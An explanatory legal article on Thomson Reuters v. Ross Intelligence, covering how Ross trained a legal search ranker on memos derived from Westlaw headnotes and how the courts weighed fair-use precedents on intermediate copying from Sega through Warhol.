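# Thomson Reuters v. Ross and the precedents on intermediate copying

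## What Ross copied and the legal question it raised

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is a United States copyright case about a company that trained a legal search engine on a competitor's writing but never showed that writing to its users. The competitor, Thomson Reuters, owns Westlaw, a subscription service lawyers use to look up court opinions. Ross Intelligence (ROSS in its own filings) was a startup that grew out of a 2014 IBM contest that its three founders entered as University of Toronto students. Ross asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because the two companies were competitors. Ross then bought training material from a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, whose staff based much of it on Westlaw's content. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in federal court in Delaware on May 6, 2020.

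Ross's main defense was fair use, a doctrine of US copyright law that excuses some unlicensed copying after a court weighs four statutory factors. Judge Stephanos Bibas (2023), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, sent that defense to a jury, but he postponed the trial shortly before it was due to start and asked for new briefs. Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, then rejected the defense on summary judgment, which lets a judge decide without a trial when no material fact is in real dispute. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld that decision on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* described the ruling as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross had closed years earlier and blamed the cost of the lawsuit,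 an explanation Thomson Reuters disputes.

### One headnote, step by step

Westlaw reproduces court opinions, which anyone may copy, and adds material of its own. This case centers on its headnotes, short statements of points of law written by Westlaw's editors. Headnotes appear above the opinion, and each links to a passage in it. In the appeals court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the editors are instructed to keep a headnote to 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's language, but to make sure the headnote makes sense to someone who has not read the opinion it accompanies. Westlaw also files each headnote under a numbered topic in its Key Number System so that researchers can collect cases on the same point.

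The real headnotes and training questions are under seal. Bibas therefore made up an example from *Feist v. Rural Telephone*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision about telephone directories that defines originality in copyright. He set a training question beside a headnote and the sentence in the opinion. Here are the three texts, cut into matching parts:

| Part | Training question | Headnote | Court opinion |
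|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Does originality for copyright purposes mean | Originality, for copyright purposes, means | Original, as the term is used in copyright, means only |
| First condition | that the work was independently created | that the work was independently created | that the work was independently created |
| Aside | (absent) | (absent) | by the author (as opposed to copied from other works) |
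| Second condition | and has some minimal degree of creativity? | and has some minimal degree of creativity. | and that it possesses at least some minimal degree of creativity. |

The question repeats the headnote with its first few words reordered. Both omit the Court's aside and use "has" where the Court wrote "possesses at least". A writer working directly from *Feist* would probably not have made the same small changes as Westlaw's editor, and Bibas treated that kind of match as strong circumstantial evidence of copying.

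Thomson Reuters' *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025) reproduces part of the guide that LegalEase's writers used. In the guide's example, the writer is to take a headnote on abandoned property in Nevada, which states that a court may infer abandonment from a person's acts, and rewrite it as a question. The writers went through Westlaw topic by topic. For forgery, the instructions listed one heading with 293 headnotes and counted these as 293 possible memos. Bibas noted that the guide also warned against simply pasting in headnotes. Ross maintained that it learned only later where the questions came from, but on appeal it did not contest that LegalEase had copied headnotes or that Ross was responsible for LegalEase's actions.

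Each question headed a Bulk Memo, one of the roughly 25,000 training documents that LegalEase made for Ross. Below it were four to six passages from court opinions, each graded "great" if it answered the question completely, "good" if mostly, "topical" if somewhat and "irrelevant" if not at all. Montgomery-Reeves found that the great passage was most often the one that Westlaw's editors had already linked to the headnote. In the *Feist* example, it would probably be the sentence in the right-hand column. So LegalEase often took from Westlaw both the wording of the question and an editor's judgment about which passage answers it.

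LegalEase added the weaker answers itself, and they mattered to the training. In the Third Circuit's *Transcript from the audio recording of the oral argument* (2026), Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, tells the judges that a model needs wrong answers as well as right ones. A program trained only on good matches has no bad ones to compare them with.

According to ROSS Intelligence's *Redacted Page Proof Brief for Appellant* (2025), Ross's software next removed common words such as "is" and "of" and reduced the rest to their dictionary forms, so that "swam" and "swimming" both became "swim". It then described each pairing of a question with a passage by 27 numbers, called features. A simple feature might measure how many words the two texts share. That measure can't distinguish "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog", so Ross added features meant to capture grammar, meaning and context.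 Ross also entered each pair's grade as a number from 0 to 3, so the *Feist* pair would by then have been 27 numbers and a grade.

Ross fed these rows to LambdaMART, an open-source program that learns to rank items. The program learned from the graded examples which combinations of features tend to mark a great passage and which tend to mark an irrelevant one. It could then rank passages for questions that weren't in any memo. Ross's lawyers told Bibas that the company used 80% of the memos for the initial training and 20% to check the results.

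Customers saw none of this. When someone typed a question in plain English, a keyword search pulled candidate passages from about ten million opinions, the trained model ranked them, and the screen showed quotations from the opinions. A lawyer who asked what originality means might get the sentence from *Feist*, which is in the public domain, but would not get the headnote or LegalEase's question. Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025) also notes that a Ross user would never see a headnote. The tool was not generative AI, meaning AI that writes new content, because it only returned passages that judges had already written.

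The parties agree about that output but dispute what came before it. ROSS Intelligence said that its model did not "capture or retain the actual expression" in the memos. Thomson Reuters replied that Ross had copied the memos several times to train the model. Both can be true, because a finished ranking model may contain no sentences even though building it left copies behind. In his first opinion, Bibas listed copies that Thomson Reuters had identified on Ross's servers, in its machine-learning portal, on employees' computers and elsewhere. The lawsuit is about those copies and the questions LegalEase wrote.

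Ross did not need Westlaw's headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves asked Davies at the argument whether Ross could have written its own questions from the same opinions, and he said yes. The headnotes saved work, and one witness said they offered "an easy way" of framing questions.

### How much Ross took

LegalEase delivered about 25,000 Bulk Memos, for which Ross paid $1 million. Thomson Reuters accused Ross of infringing 21,787 headnotes, then asked for summary judgment on smaller batches. The batch that mattered came from the work of Ross's own expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross. She had matched every memo question with the most similar headnote, and every headnote with the most similar passage in the opinion, and scored both resemblances from one to five. The batch consisted of the 2,830 instances in which the question was close to a headnote from after 1927 (older ones are out of copyright) and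 the headnote was not a near-verbatim copy of the opinion.

Bibas reviewed 3,384 of the headnotes in that batch one by one, setting aside another 554 because the parties disagreed about whether their registrations were still valid. He held that Ross had infringed 2,243 of them, because he thought no reasonable jury could find otherwise, but left it to a jury to decide whether any of those copyrights had expired. The number could grow, because he left the remaining headnotes for trial, along with claims about the Key Number System and about 500 annotated opinions that LegalEase had sent.

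Arguing for Ross, Davies told the appeals judges that Ross had trained on 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That figure covers all 21,787 headnotes that Thomson Reuters accused Ross of taking (0.078% of the total). The 2,243 that Bibas held infringed make up 0.008%.

The share Ross copied also depends on what counts as the work. Ross copied a very small part of Westlaw as a whole, but if each headnote is a separate work, it copied thousands of works, many of them almost entirely.

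### Why a headnote can have a copyright

The Supreme Court held in *Banks v. Manchester* (1888) that nobody owns the text of a court opinion, because the work of judges is the law itself and every citizen must be free to publish it. A private editor's writing about an opinion can be copyrighted if it is original, which under *Feist* requires only independent creation and a minimal degree of creativity. Bibas compared an editor who picks one point out of a long opinion to a sculptor, whose choices about what to cut away turn an uncopyrightable block of marble into a copyrightable work. Ross replied that Westlaw trained its editors to stay as close to the judge's words as they could, and that there are only so many ways to state a holding accurately. This argument is strongest for headnotes that repeat the opinion verbatim, on which Bibas granted no summary judgment, and weaker for the 2,243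 he selected because their wording departs from the opinion's. The appeals court agreed that the headnotes were original enough. Copyright protects only the editor's expression, so anyone may still read *Feist* and write their own sentence about originality.

### The four factors and the copy nobody sees

Because the headnotes were original and the copying was proven, Ross needed a defense. Section 107 of the Copyright Act gives courts four factors to weigh in deciding whether a use is fair. The first is the purpose and character of the use. A commercial purpose counts against the copier, while a transformative use, one with a further purpose or different character from the original's, counts in the copier's favor. The second is the nature of the copied work, with a novel getting more protection than a factual summary. The third is the amount taken, including whether the copier took the most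 valuable part. The fourth is the effect on the work's market or value. Courts may give some factors more weight than others, and Bibas, like many judges before him, gave the most weight to the first and fourth.

Fair use is a defense, so the defendant bears the burden of proof. Davies accepted at the Third Circuit argument that this holds for the fourth factor too, so Ross had to show that its copying did not harm the market. He also complained that this was nearly impossible, because Westlaw has the subscriber numbers that would settle the matter. The complaint has some merit, but under the rule a thin record on market harm still counts against Ross.

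Ross did what lawyers call intermediate copying, which means copying material while making a product when that material does not appear in what the public receives. Such copying can still infringe, because a copyright owner's exclusive right to reproduce the work is separate from the right to distribute it. Bibas pointed out that even hosting a copy on a server counts as making one. Ross therefore had to show that its copying was fair use, even though the public never saw the headnotes. It relied on a line of decisions that excused companies for copying a rival's software while developing their own products.

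Ross described its purpose as teaching a machine how legal questions relate to the passages that answer them, which is not what a lawyer does with a headnote. Thomson Reuters described it as building a replacement for Westlaw. Both descriptions fit the facts, and the first fair use factor depends largely on which one a court treats as the purpose of the copying.

The fourth factor, the effect on the market for the original work, also depends on whether one looks at Ross's search results or at its whole service. Nobody could read the search results in place of Westlaw's headnotes, because the results contained none. But a law firm could drop Westlaw and subscribe to Ross, and Montgomery-Reeves noted that some firms did. The legal question is whether a copy that no customer sees is fair use because of what it helps to build.

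## Five precedents on copying: Sega, Connectix, Google Books, Google v. Oracle and Warhol

Courts had faced that question long before Ross, mostly in disputes over software. In two decisions, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found it fair use for companies to copy a rival's code to learn how it worked. The federal appeals court in New York later found that Google's scanning of millions of books was also fair use. The Supreme Court's fair use decisions of 2021 and 2023 concern copied material that stayed in the finished product. The Supreme Court's decisions bind every federal court, while a federal judge in Delaware, where Thomson Reuters sued, may choose whether to follow the three appeals court decisions.

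### Sega: taking games apart to make compatible ones

Sega sold the Genesis game console and cartridges for it. Accolade, an independent game company, wanted its own games to run on the Genesis. It considered taking a license from Sega but decided against it because the license would have made Sega the only manufacturer of Accolade's games.

Accolade could find the technical requirements only in Sega's own products, which contained them as object code, a machine-readable form that people cannot practically read without first copying and translating it. Its engineers bought a console and three games, wired a decompiler into the console, and printed the programs as source code, the form in which programmers write. This translation is called disassembly. The engineers compared the three printouts to find what the games had in common, then loaded the code back into a computer and changed it to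 see what happened. Finally, they wrote a manual describing what a game must do to run on a Genesis. They said the manual contained none of Sega's code. Accolade used it to adapt its games, most of which it had already developed for other machines.

Accolade's published games did contain a little of Sega's code. A later version of the Genesis checked each cartridge for the letters S-E-G-A and would not run a game without them, so Accolade added a short file with those letters to its games. The file took up 20 to 25 bytes in games of at least 500,000 bytes.

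In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc*, Judge Stephen Reinhardt (1992) rejected Accolade's argument that copying during development is lawful as long as the final product does not resemble the original. He held that the owner's exclusive right to reproduce a work has no exception for the early stages of someone else's project. Accolade's printouts and computer files were copies, so they could infringe "regardless of whether the end product of the copying also infringes". This part of the holding favors copyright owners, and it meant that Accolade needed a defense.

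Accolade's fair use defense succeeded. Copyright protects the way a programmer writes a program but not the ideas in it or the functions it performs. With most functional works, people can use the unprotected parts without copying the rest, as when someone reads an accounting textbook and uses its bookkeeping system. This isn't possible with object code, because even a programmer who translates it by hand makes a copy by writing down the result. Reinhardt reasoned that if disassembly were always unfair, Sega would get a monopoly over functions that Congress had left unprotected, without meeting the stricter requirements for a patent.

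The trial judge had thought Accolade had alternatives to disassembly. One was to peel the chips apart and examine them, but this yields only a physical diagram of the object code, which someone must still translate. The other was a "clean room", where programmers work from a specification and never see the rival's code, but someone had to disassemble Sega's games to write the specification. Reinhardt therefore found no real alternative. On that basis he held, in a sentence later courts rely on, that disassembly is fair use as a matter of law when it is "the only way to gain access" to a program's unprotected ideas and functions and the copier has a legitimate reason for wanting them.

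Accolade had a legitimate reason for copying, since it wanted compatibility and, as far as the evidence showed, was not trying to avoid creative work of its own. Reinhardt gave little weight to its commercial motive because the immediate purpose of the copying was study. On market harm, he distinguished replacing a work from entering the market for works of the same type. A sports fan might well buy both Accolade's *Mike Ditka Power Football* and Sega's *Joe Montana Football*. Only the amount taken counted against Accolade, which had copied whole programs, but Reinhardt thought this mattered very little when the final use was so limited.

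The Federal Circuit had ruled the same way on almost identical facts a little over a month earlier, in a dispute between Atari and Nintendo, according to Digital Law Online, a treatise on software and internet law. Reinhardt still called the question "fairly debatable" and kept the rule narrow. He noted that many programs show on the screen what they do, and that an engineer could probably study those without examining the code. He also left Sega free to sue over the finished games. Accolade needed the copy to reach something that Sega did not own, so *Sega* does not excuse a copy just because the public never sees it.

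### Connectix: building a rival to the console

Accolade's customers still had to own a Genesis, but Connectix sold a substitute for Sony's PlayStation console. Its Virtual Game Station was an emulator, software that let people play PlayStation discs on an ordinary computer.

Connectix had to imitate both the PlayStation's hardware and its BIOS, the built-in program that operates the console. Its engineers copied the BIOS from a chip in a PlayStation they had bought, ran it on their computers with their unfinished emulator, and watched the signals that passed between the two. Each time they started a computer, it copied the BIOS into memory again. When watching the signals was not enough, they disassembled parts of the BIOS. Connectix then wrote its own version, and the finished product contained none of Sony's code, which makes this the purest example of intermediate copying among the five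 cases.

Sony objected that much of the copying was unnecessary. Connectix could have disassembled the whole BIOS first, written its own, and used its own version to develop the rest of the emulator. A Connectix engineer admitted that using Sony's was easier. In *Sony Computer Entertainment Inc. v. Connectix Corp.* (2000), Judge William Canby assumed that Sony was right about the alternative but still ruled against Sony. He wrote that *Sega* was about "the necessity of the method," not how many times it was used. Most of the copies came from restarting computers, so Connectix could have avoided them by leaving the machines on. Canby thought a rule that depended on such details would be easy to manipulate and would often push engineers toward the less efficient solution.

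This made the *Sega* test easier to meet, but Canby still applied it. He first asked whether Connectix could have reached the unprotected functions without copying, and Sony did not dispute that Connectix had to copy. Connectix had tried attaching an analyzer to the outside of the BIOS chip, which apparently required no copy, but the analyzer picked up only signals between chips and nothing that happened inside them. Once copying was unavoidable, Canby let the engineers choose how to do it. The trial judge had distinguished studying Sony's code, which *Sega* allowed, from using it to develop a product. Canby rejected that distinction because Accolade had also experimented with Sega's code.

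Canby accepted that Sony might lose console sales, but he called the emulator "a legitimate competitor in the market for platforms" that play Sony's games. He held that Sony's copyright in the BIOS gave it no monopoly over that market. His conclusion depended on finding the emulator "modestly transformative", because it let people play in new places and Connectix had written entirely new code for it. He reached that view by looking at the finished product. If he had looked only at the copies on the engineers' computers, he would have found Sony's BIOS serving much the same purpose as before.

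### Google Books: whole copies in storage, fragments on the screen

In the Google Books case, three authors sued Google for copying books, which people buy to read, whereas a BIOS is valuable for what it does. Google began scanning books from major research libraries in 2004 and had copied more than 20 million by the time of the appeal. It turned the scans into searchable text and kept complete copies on its servers. Anyone could search for a word and get a list of the books that contained it, with the number of times it appeared in each and up to three short extracts, called snippets.

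The Second Circuit's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015) found the search tool highly transformative because it gave people information about books rather than the books themselves. Snippets furthered that purpose by helping readers judge whether a book was relevant. For example, a reader interested in Einstein's theories might find a book that mentions Einstein 39 times, and a snippet could show that Einstein is the author's cat. Google had copied every word, which normally counts against a copier, but the court considered complete copying "literally necessary" because a tool that covered only part of a book could not reliably tell a user whether a word appears in it.

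Snippets showed the public some of the books' text, so the court examined them separately. It asked how much the copying "made accessible to a public for which it may serve as a competing substitute". This part of the decision matters most for intermediate copying because it shifts attention from the size of the hidden copy to what people can get out of it.

Google Books showed searchers only a little of each book. A snippet was normally an eighth of a page, or three lines in a book with 24 lines to a page. A search term always produced the same three snippets from a book, each from a different page. Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one page in every ten, which removed about 22% of the text. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks and other books where a few lines might be all a reader wanted. The plaintiffs' lawyers hired researchers who spent weeks trying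 to extract as much as possible from the plaintiffs' books, but they never got as much as 16% of any book, and what they collected was mostly scattered fragments.

The court accepted that the authors would lose some sales because of Google. A student who needs the year in which Franklin Roosevelt caught polio might find it in a snippet and never buy the biography. But the year is a fact, which the biographer does not own, and the court required a significant loss caused by people reading the author's own expression through Google. It also rejected the argument that Google had taken a licensing market from the authors. The licenses they cited allowed people to read substantial parts of a book, and copyright does not give authors an exclusive right to supply information about their books.

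These conclusions depended on how Google had built the service. The court wrote that a coherent block amounting to 16% of a book would raise "a very different question", and that the authors would have had a strong claim if Google had opened the full scans to the public. Google's defense might also have failed if storing the scans had exposed the authors to an unreasonable risk of theft, but Google showed that it kept the scans on computers walled off from the internet.

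The Second Circuit also warned that a new purpose is not always enough. A copier must justify taking someone's expression and cannot take it wholesale merely because it would convey the copier's own message well. Google could justify its copying because it supplied information about the books it had scanned.

### Google v. Oracle: copied code that stayed in the product

When Google developed its Android phone software, it wanted to attract the roughly six million programmers who already knew Java, a language created by Sun Microsystems. Google discussed a license with Sun, but the talks failed, apparently because Sun wanted programs written for Android to run on other systems. Google then wrote millions of lines of its own code and copied about 11,500 lines of Sun's. Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and sued Google.

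The copied lines were declaring code, the part of a programming interface that names and organizes tasks. To find the larger of two numbers, for example, a programmer can type `java.lang.Math.max(4, 6)`. Declaring code connects that command to a separate program, the implementing code, which makes the comparison. Google wrote its own implementing code but copied the declaring code for 37 groups of tasks so that programmers could keep using commands they knew.

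The 11,500 lines that Google copied remained in Android, where programmers relied on them, so the copying was not intermediate. In *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* (2021), the Supreme Court nevertheless found fair use by six votes to two, after assuming for the sake of argument that the lines could be copyrighted. The majority cited *Sega* and *Connectix* as examples of how fair use applies to software, but it did not need to decide whether intermediate copies deserve special treatment.

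Google had used the lines partly for the same reason Sun wrote them, to let programmers call up tasks. The Supreme Court thought that ending the analysis there would leave almost no room for fair use of software, since nearly anyone who copies a program wants it to do what it already does. It looked instead at Google's more specific purpose, which was to create a new platform for smartphones when Sun had designed its interface for desktops and laptops. In a sentence that later courts quote, the Court limited this reasoning by noting that Google had reimplemented an interface, "taking only what was needed" for programmers to apply their existing skills in a new and transformative program.

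Google's need to copy was weaker than Accolade's in *Sega*. Google could have written its own declaring code, as the lower appeals court had pointed out, and had done so for most of Android's interface. But programmers would then have had to learn new commands for familiar tasks, and the majority thought attracting them might have been prohibitively difficult. Much of the value of the copied lines came from the time programmers had spent learning them. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief for Google, highlights the majority's warning that enforcing Oracle's copyright would turn those lines into "a lock limiting the future creativity of new programs".

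The other factors also favored fair use. The majority placed declaring code further from the core of copyright than most programs because it was closely tied to ideas that copyright does not protect. Google copied 0.4% of the interface's 2.86 million lines, although this was nearly all the declaring code for the tasks concerned. Android was not a market substitute for Sun's product.

Google v. Oracle settled how judges and juries divide the fair use question in later cases. A jury had found for Google, and Google argued that judges should defer to the verdict. The Supreme Court held that juries decide disputed facts, such as whether a market suffered harm, but that judges decide whether those facts amount to fair use.

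### Warhol: the same purpose needs a justification

*Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts v. Goldsmith* (2023) concerned a published portrait based on a photograph, rather than software or hidden copies. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to let an artist use one of the photographs as a reference for a single illustration. The artist, Andy Warhol, also made a series of other portraits from it. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company, Condé Nast, paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put one of these, *Orange Prince*, on the cover of a commemorative issue, and paid Goldsmith nothing.

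The foundation argued that Warhol had transformed the photograph by giving it a new meaning, as a comment on celebrity. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Goldsmith. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's majority opinion considered only the first factor and only the 2016 license, and left open whether Warhol had been entitled to make the portraits. For that license, the photograph and the portrait had substantially the same purpose. Both were pictures of Prince that magazines used to illustrate stories about him, and Goldsmith also licensed her photographs for such stories.

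Under the majority's test, if the original and the copy have the same or a highly similar purpose and the copier's use is commercial, the first factor will probably count against fair use unless the copier has some other justification. A new meaning or style is relevant but not sufficient. If it were sufficient, Sotomayor reasoned, fair use would override an owner's exclusive right to adaptations, since most films add something new to the novels they come from. A parody has a justification because it must borrow from a song to make fun of it. Warhol's soup can paintings also had a justification because they used an advertising logo to comment on consumer culture. The foundation had shown no comparable reason for needing Goldsmith's photograph.

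Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that a magazine editor would never have treated the two pictures as interchangeable. That is a fair criticism of how broadly the majority described their purpose. Both pictures could illustrate a story about Prince, but only Warhol's commented on celebrity, and the outcome depended heavily on which description of purpose the Court chose.

Sotomayor also guarded against a broad reading of *Google v. Oracle*. She wrote that an innovative product does not by itself make the copying behind it transformative. Google had used Sun's code in a different computing environment, and was justified in doing so because programs need shared interfaces to communicate and programmers need them to use their skills.

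The three appeals court decisions are older than this test. Accolade and Connectix could probably still meet it, since both had to copy to reach functions that copyright did not protect. Canby's reasoning about transformation in Connectix looks weaker. The emulator ran on a different machine and contained new code, but it did much the same job as the PlayStation, so Connectix would now have to rely more on its justification for copying.

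### The five cases compared

Competition with the copyright owner did not decide these cases by itself. Connectix won even though its emulator could take console sales from Sony, while Warhol's foundation, which competed with Goldsmith for magazine licenses, lost on the first fair use factor. Connectix sold newly written code, whereas the portrait licensed to Condé Nast was built on Goldsmith's own photograph.

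| Case | Material copied | Did it stay in the product? | Was there another route? | Did the product compete with the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sega* (1992) | Object code of three games | No, except for a file of 20 to 25 bytes | No | Yes, as other games for the same console, though players might buy both |
| *Connectix* (2000) | The PlayStation's BIOS, many times over | No | Not without copying, though fewer copies might have been enough | Yes, directly with the console |
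| Google Books (2015) | The full text of more than 20 million books | Only as snippets; Google kept the full copies on its servers | No, because reliable search needs the full text | Not significantly |
| *Google v. Oracle* (2021) | About 11,500 lines of declaring code | Yes | Yes, but programmers would have had to learn new commands | No, according to the majority |
| *Warhol* (2023) | One photograph | Yes, in altered form | Yes, Goldsmith licensed her photographs | Yes, for magazine licenses |

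## How Judge Bibas applied the precedents in 2023 and 2025

### The question he left to a jury

In September 2023 Bibas thought that *Sega* and *Connectix* might win the case for Ross. He drew two reasons from *Connectix* for excusing intermediate copying: the emulator was "a wholly new product", and the finished version contained none of Sony's code. If Ross had described its software accurately, both reasons also applied to Ross. By its account, it had turned the memos' language into numbers to build a search tool that quoted only judicial opinions, and the tool could be new even though it competed with Westlaw.

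Thomson Reuters countered that Accolade and Connectix had studied how software worked, whereas Ross copied the creative decisions of Westlaw's editors because it wanted to replicate them. It also argued that turning a headnote into numbers merely translated it, and that the right to make translations belongs to the copyright owner.

Bibas decided that the first factor depended on a disputed fact about the training. If Ross's program only analyzed patterns in the headnotes' language to find passages in opinions, the copying was transformative. If Ross used the headnotes' text to make the program reproduce the editors' drafting, *Sega* and *Connectix* did not apply. He left that dispute to a jury.

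The jury might have found some truth in both accounts, because a program can learn language patterns and an editor's judgment in the same training run. Ross's program did not generate text, so it could not draft headnotes, but its training examples preserved many of the editors' choices of which passages to use.

Bibas later abandoned two other features of the 2023 opinion. He declined to "overread one decision", *Warhol*, which was only four months old, and preferred *Google v. Oracle* because it concerned technology. He also did not ask under the first factor whether Ross could have managed without the headnotes. Under the third, he required Ross to show only that copying on this scale was practically necessary, not that it needed each headnote.

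By February 2025 Bibas no longer needed the jury's answer, because he now thought the software precedents did not fit, regardless of what the program had learned. He accepted that Ross had turned the headnotes into numerical data about how legal words relate, and agreed that this hidden step made the first factor "much trickier". But with no important facts left in dispute, he could decide fair use himself, as *Google v. Oracle* allows.

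### Code and prose

Bibas's first reason for setting the precedents aside was that *Sega*, *Connectix* and *Google v. Oracle* all concerned computer code. He wrote that programs almost always serve functional purposes, so the reasons that make copying them fair do not always apply to written words.

On appeal, ROSS Intelligence pointed out that *Sega* mentions earlier disputes over intermediate copies of books, scripts and literary characters. Thomson Reuters replied persuasively that Reinhardt discussed those disputes only to explain why they did not limit an owner's right to control copying, since the plaintiffs had sued over the final works. The passage is in the part of *Sega* that favors copyright owners.

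Bibas's own 2023 opinion contains better examples for Ross. He wrote that courts had "consistently" upheld word-for-word intermediate copying when the copier did not reveal the copy to the public, citing Google Books and a Fourth Circuit decision about software that checks student papers for plagiarism. Both cases involved prose, and he mentioned neither when he wrote in 2025 that the intermediate copying cases were about code.

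Courts have ruled both ways in other cases about intermediate copying of prose and data. *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025), a friend-of-the-court brief by copyright scholars supporting Thomson Reuters, acknowledges several decisions that excused the copying. In one, copying a database was the only way to extract data that nobody owned. In another, the copies preserved a fragile seventy-year-old manuscript and helped to authenticate it. The brief contrasts these with *Texaco*, in which the Second Circuit refused to excuse an oil company for photocopying journal articles for its scientists, even though the scientists' own work did not infringe. The difference between code and prose cannot explain these results, but the reason for copying explains them better.

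Bibas's distinction is more convincing as a point about function. A headnote has a practical use, leading a lawyer to a passage, but a differently worded sentence could do this equally well. An engineer imitating Sony's BIOS had much less freedom, because PlayStation games would run only if the new program did what the old one did. Ross therefore went too far in arguing that headnotes are functional too because they repeat the law as closely as they can. Aistars and colleagues also overstated their case by calling headnotes "purely expressive".

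### Whether Ross needed the headnotes

Bibas's second and stronger reason was that the companies in the software cases had to copy to innovate. Ross already owned a collection of court opinions, which anyone may read and copy. According to Thomson Reuters, Ross's expert admitted that Ross could have developed its platform independently.

However, Bibas made two mistakes in describing the precedents. He wrote that Google's copying was "necessary for different programs to speak to each other". In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court used those words to describe shared interfaces in general, when reporting what the jury had heard. The Court did not hold that Google had to copy Sun's declaring code, and Google could have written its own. Bibas therefore overstated Google's need to copy.

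He also described *Sega* and *Connectix* as cases about copying source code, but Accolade and Connectix started from object code, as he had correctly said of Accolade in 2023. The error weakens his argument. Those companies needed to copy because people cannot practically read object code, whereas Ross's staff could read a court opinion.

Another quotation Bibas used from *Google v. Oracle* supported him better. In it, the Supreme Court summarized *Connectix* as allowing intermediate copying "necessary to reverse engineer access to unprotected functional elements", so the Court also understood *Connectix* as a case about need.

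ROSS Intelligence replied that no precedent requires copying to be necessary "in the abstract". It cited Canby's statement in *Connectix* that engineers need not choose the least efficient solution, and argued that it therefore didn't matter whether Ross could have taken legal holdings straight from the opinions. At the Third Circuit argument, Davies said that there is "no strict necessity requirement" and that a copier needs only a legitimate purpose.

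He was partly right. Google won without showing that it had no alternative, and Canby did not require Connectix to make as few copies as possible. But Canby let the engineers choose their method only after finding that they could not reach the BIOS's functions without copying. Ross could have avoided copying headnotes. Davies's version of *Sega* also includes the requirement of a legitimate reason but omits the requirement that copying be the only way to gain access.

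*Google v. Oracle* is therefore Ross's best precedent on necessity, but Google wanted Sun's particular lines because millions of programmers had already learned them. Bibas drew this distinction later in his opinion, noting that the interface was valuable because programmers were used to it. Ross's customers never saw a headnote, so they had no habits for Ross to accommodate. Ross told the appeals court that the headnotes' wording was "fundamentally fungible" for its training, and Davies said that any other 0.08% of them would have worked. Ross made these points to show that it had not taken the heart of Westlaw, but they also suggest that it had no particular need for Westlaw's sentences.

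The remaining justification for Ross's copying is that it saved time and money. Davies told the judges that Ross, as a startup, was under "huge time pressure". Aistars and colleagues cite *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a 1994 Supreme Court decision on song parody, which held that copying to avoid the drudgery of writing something fresh weakens a claim of fairness. Engineers at Connectix also copied partly for convenience, but that was not their only justification.

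### Comparing the products and not the training

After setting aside the software precedents, Bibas turned to *Warhol*. Ross admitted that its use was commercial, so the result depended on whether Ross's purpose matched Westlaw's and, if so, whether Ross had another justification for copying.

Bibas compared the two companies' services. A Ross customer asked a question and received passages from existing opinions, and Bibas thought this resembled the way Westlaw uses headnotes and key numbers to bring up cases. He would have found a large difference if he had compared what each company did with a headnote, since Westlaw shows headnotes to lawyers and Ross fed them to a program. He concluded that Ross had copied headnotes to save itself work in building a rival to Westlaw. In his view, the purposes matched, and Ross had no other justification because it did not need to copy.

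ROSS Intelligence called this an oversimplification. It said that all legal research platforms return opinions, so on Bibas's reasoning anyone who trained a platform on headnotes would share Westlaw's purpose, however new the technology. Ross also argued that *Warhol* was very different because it concerned two pictures that magazines published alongside articles about the same musician.

Aistars and colleagues answered that Warhol, too, had copied for a new purpose, to make art. The Supreme Court still looked at the later use of that art in a magazine. The comparison gives Thomson Reuters only limited support, because the magazine's picture still contained Goldsmith's photograph and the Court was judging the licensing of that picture. By contrast, Thomson Reuters sued over copies made during development, and Ross's search results contained nothing from a headnote.

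*Connectix* offers better support for looking at the finished product, because Canby did so when he found the emulator modestly transformative. Ross could hardly rely on Canby's decision and then object to his method. Yet that method might have produced a different answer in Ross's case, since Canby thought a substitute for Sony's console was new enough. Bibas could find Ross's purpose too similar because *Warhol* had since made the test stricter. He also noted that he was ruling only on non-generative AI.

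Thomson Reuters also argued that the first factor should take account of bad faith, since Ross had asked for a license, been refused and then obtained the material through LegalEase. Bibas dismissed this argument in 2023 because fair use doesn't require permission. In 2025 he thought a jury might find bad faith, but said it would not change the result.

### Google Books on the third factor only

Bibas found that the third factor, the amount taken, favored Ross. He relied on Google Books, which measures this factor by how much of the work the copying makes available to the public, and Ross showed its customers no headnotes. He was not persuaded by Ross's argument that it had copied only a tiny percentage of Westlaw, pointing out that the Supreme Court had treated 300 words from President Ford's memoirs as the heart of the book.

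In 2023, Judge Bibas took his definition of transformative use from *Google Books*, as a use that communicates something new or expands the original's utility. In 2025, he took the definition from *Warhol* and did not mention *Google Books* when he discussed transformative use. He never explained why Google's search tool had a different purpose from the books it copied while Ross's had the same purpose as Westlaw. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, the copyright scholar Sag (2025) called the finding about Ross's purpose "puzzling", since Bibas acknowledged under the third factor that Ross's system produced judicial opinions, not headnotes. On appeal, Ross argued that its tool was at least as transformative as Google's because it searched by meaning, not just by keyword.

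Thomson Reuters explained how Google's tool differed from Ross's, which Bibas had not done. Google's tool gave people information about the books and directed readers to them, while Ross's gave no information about headnotes and sent nobody to Westlaw. The reasons for copying also differed, because Google's search required whole books, but Ross could have trained on questions it wrote itself.

At the Third Circuit argument, Thomson Reuters' lawyer, Dale Cendali, said that Bibas had misapplied Google Books on the third factor. She argued that the decision was about whether people would read snippets instead of books, and that they would not. She considered it irrelevant that customers could not see the headnotes, because Ross had built its whole platform on Westlaw.

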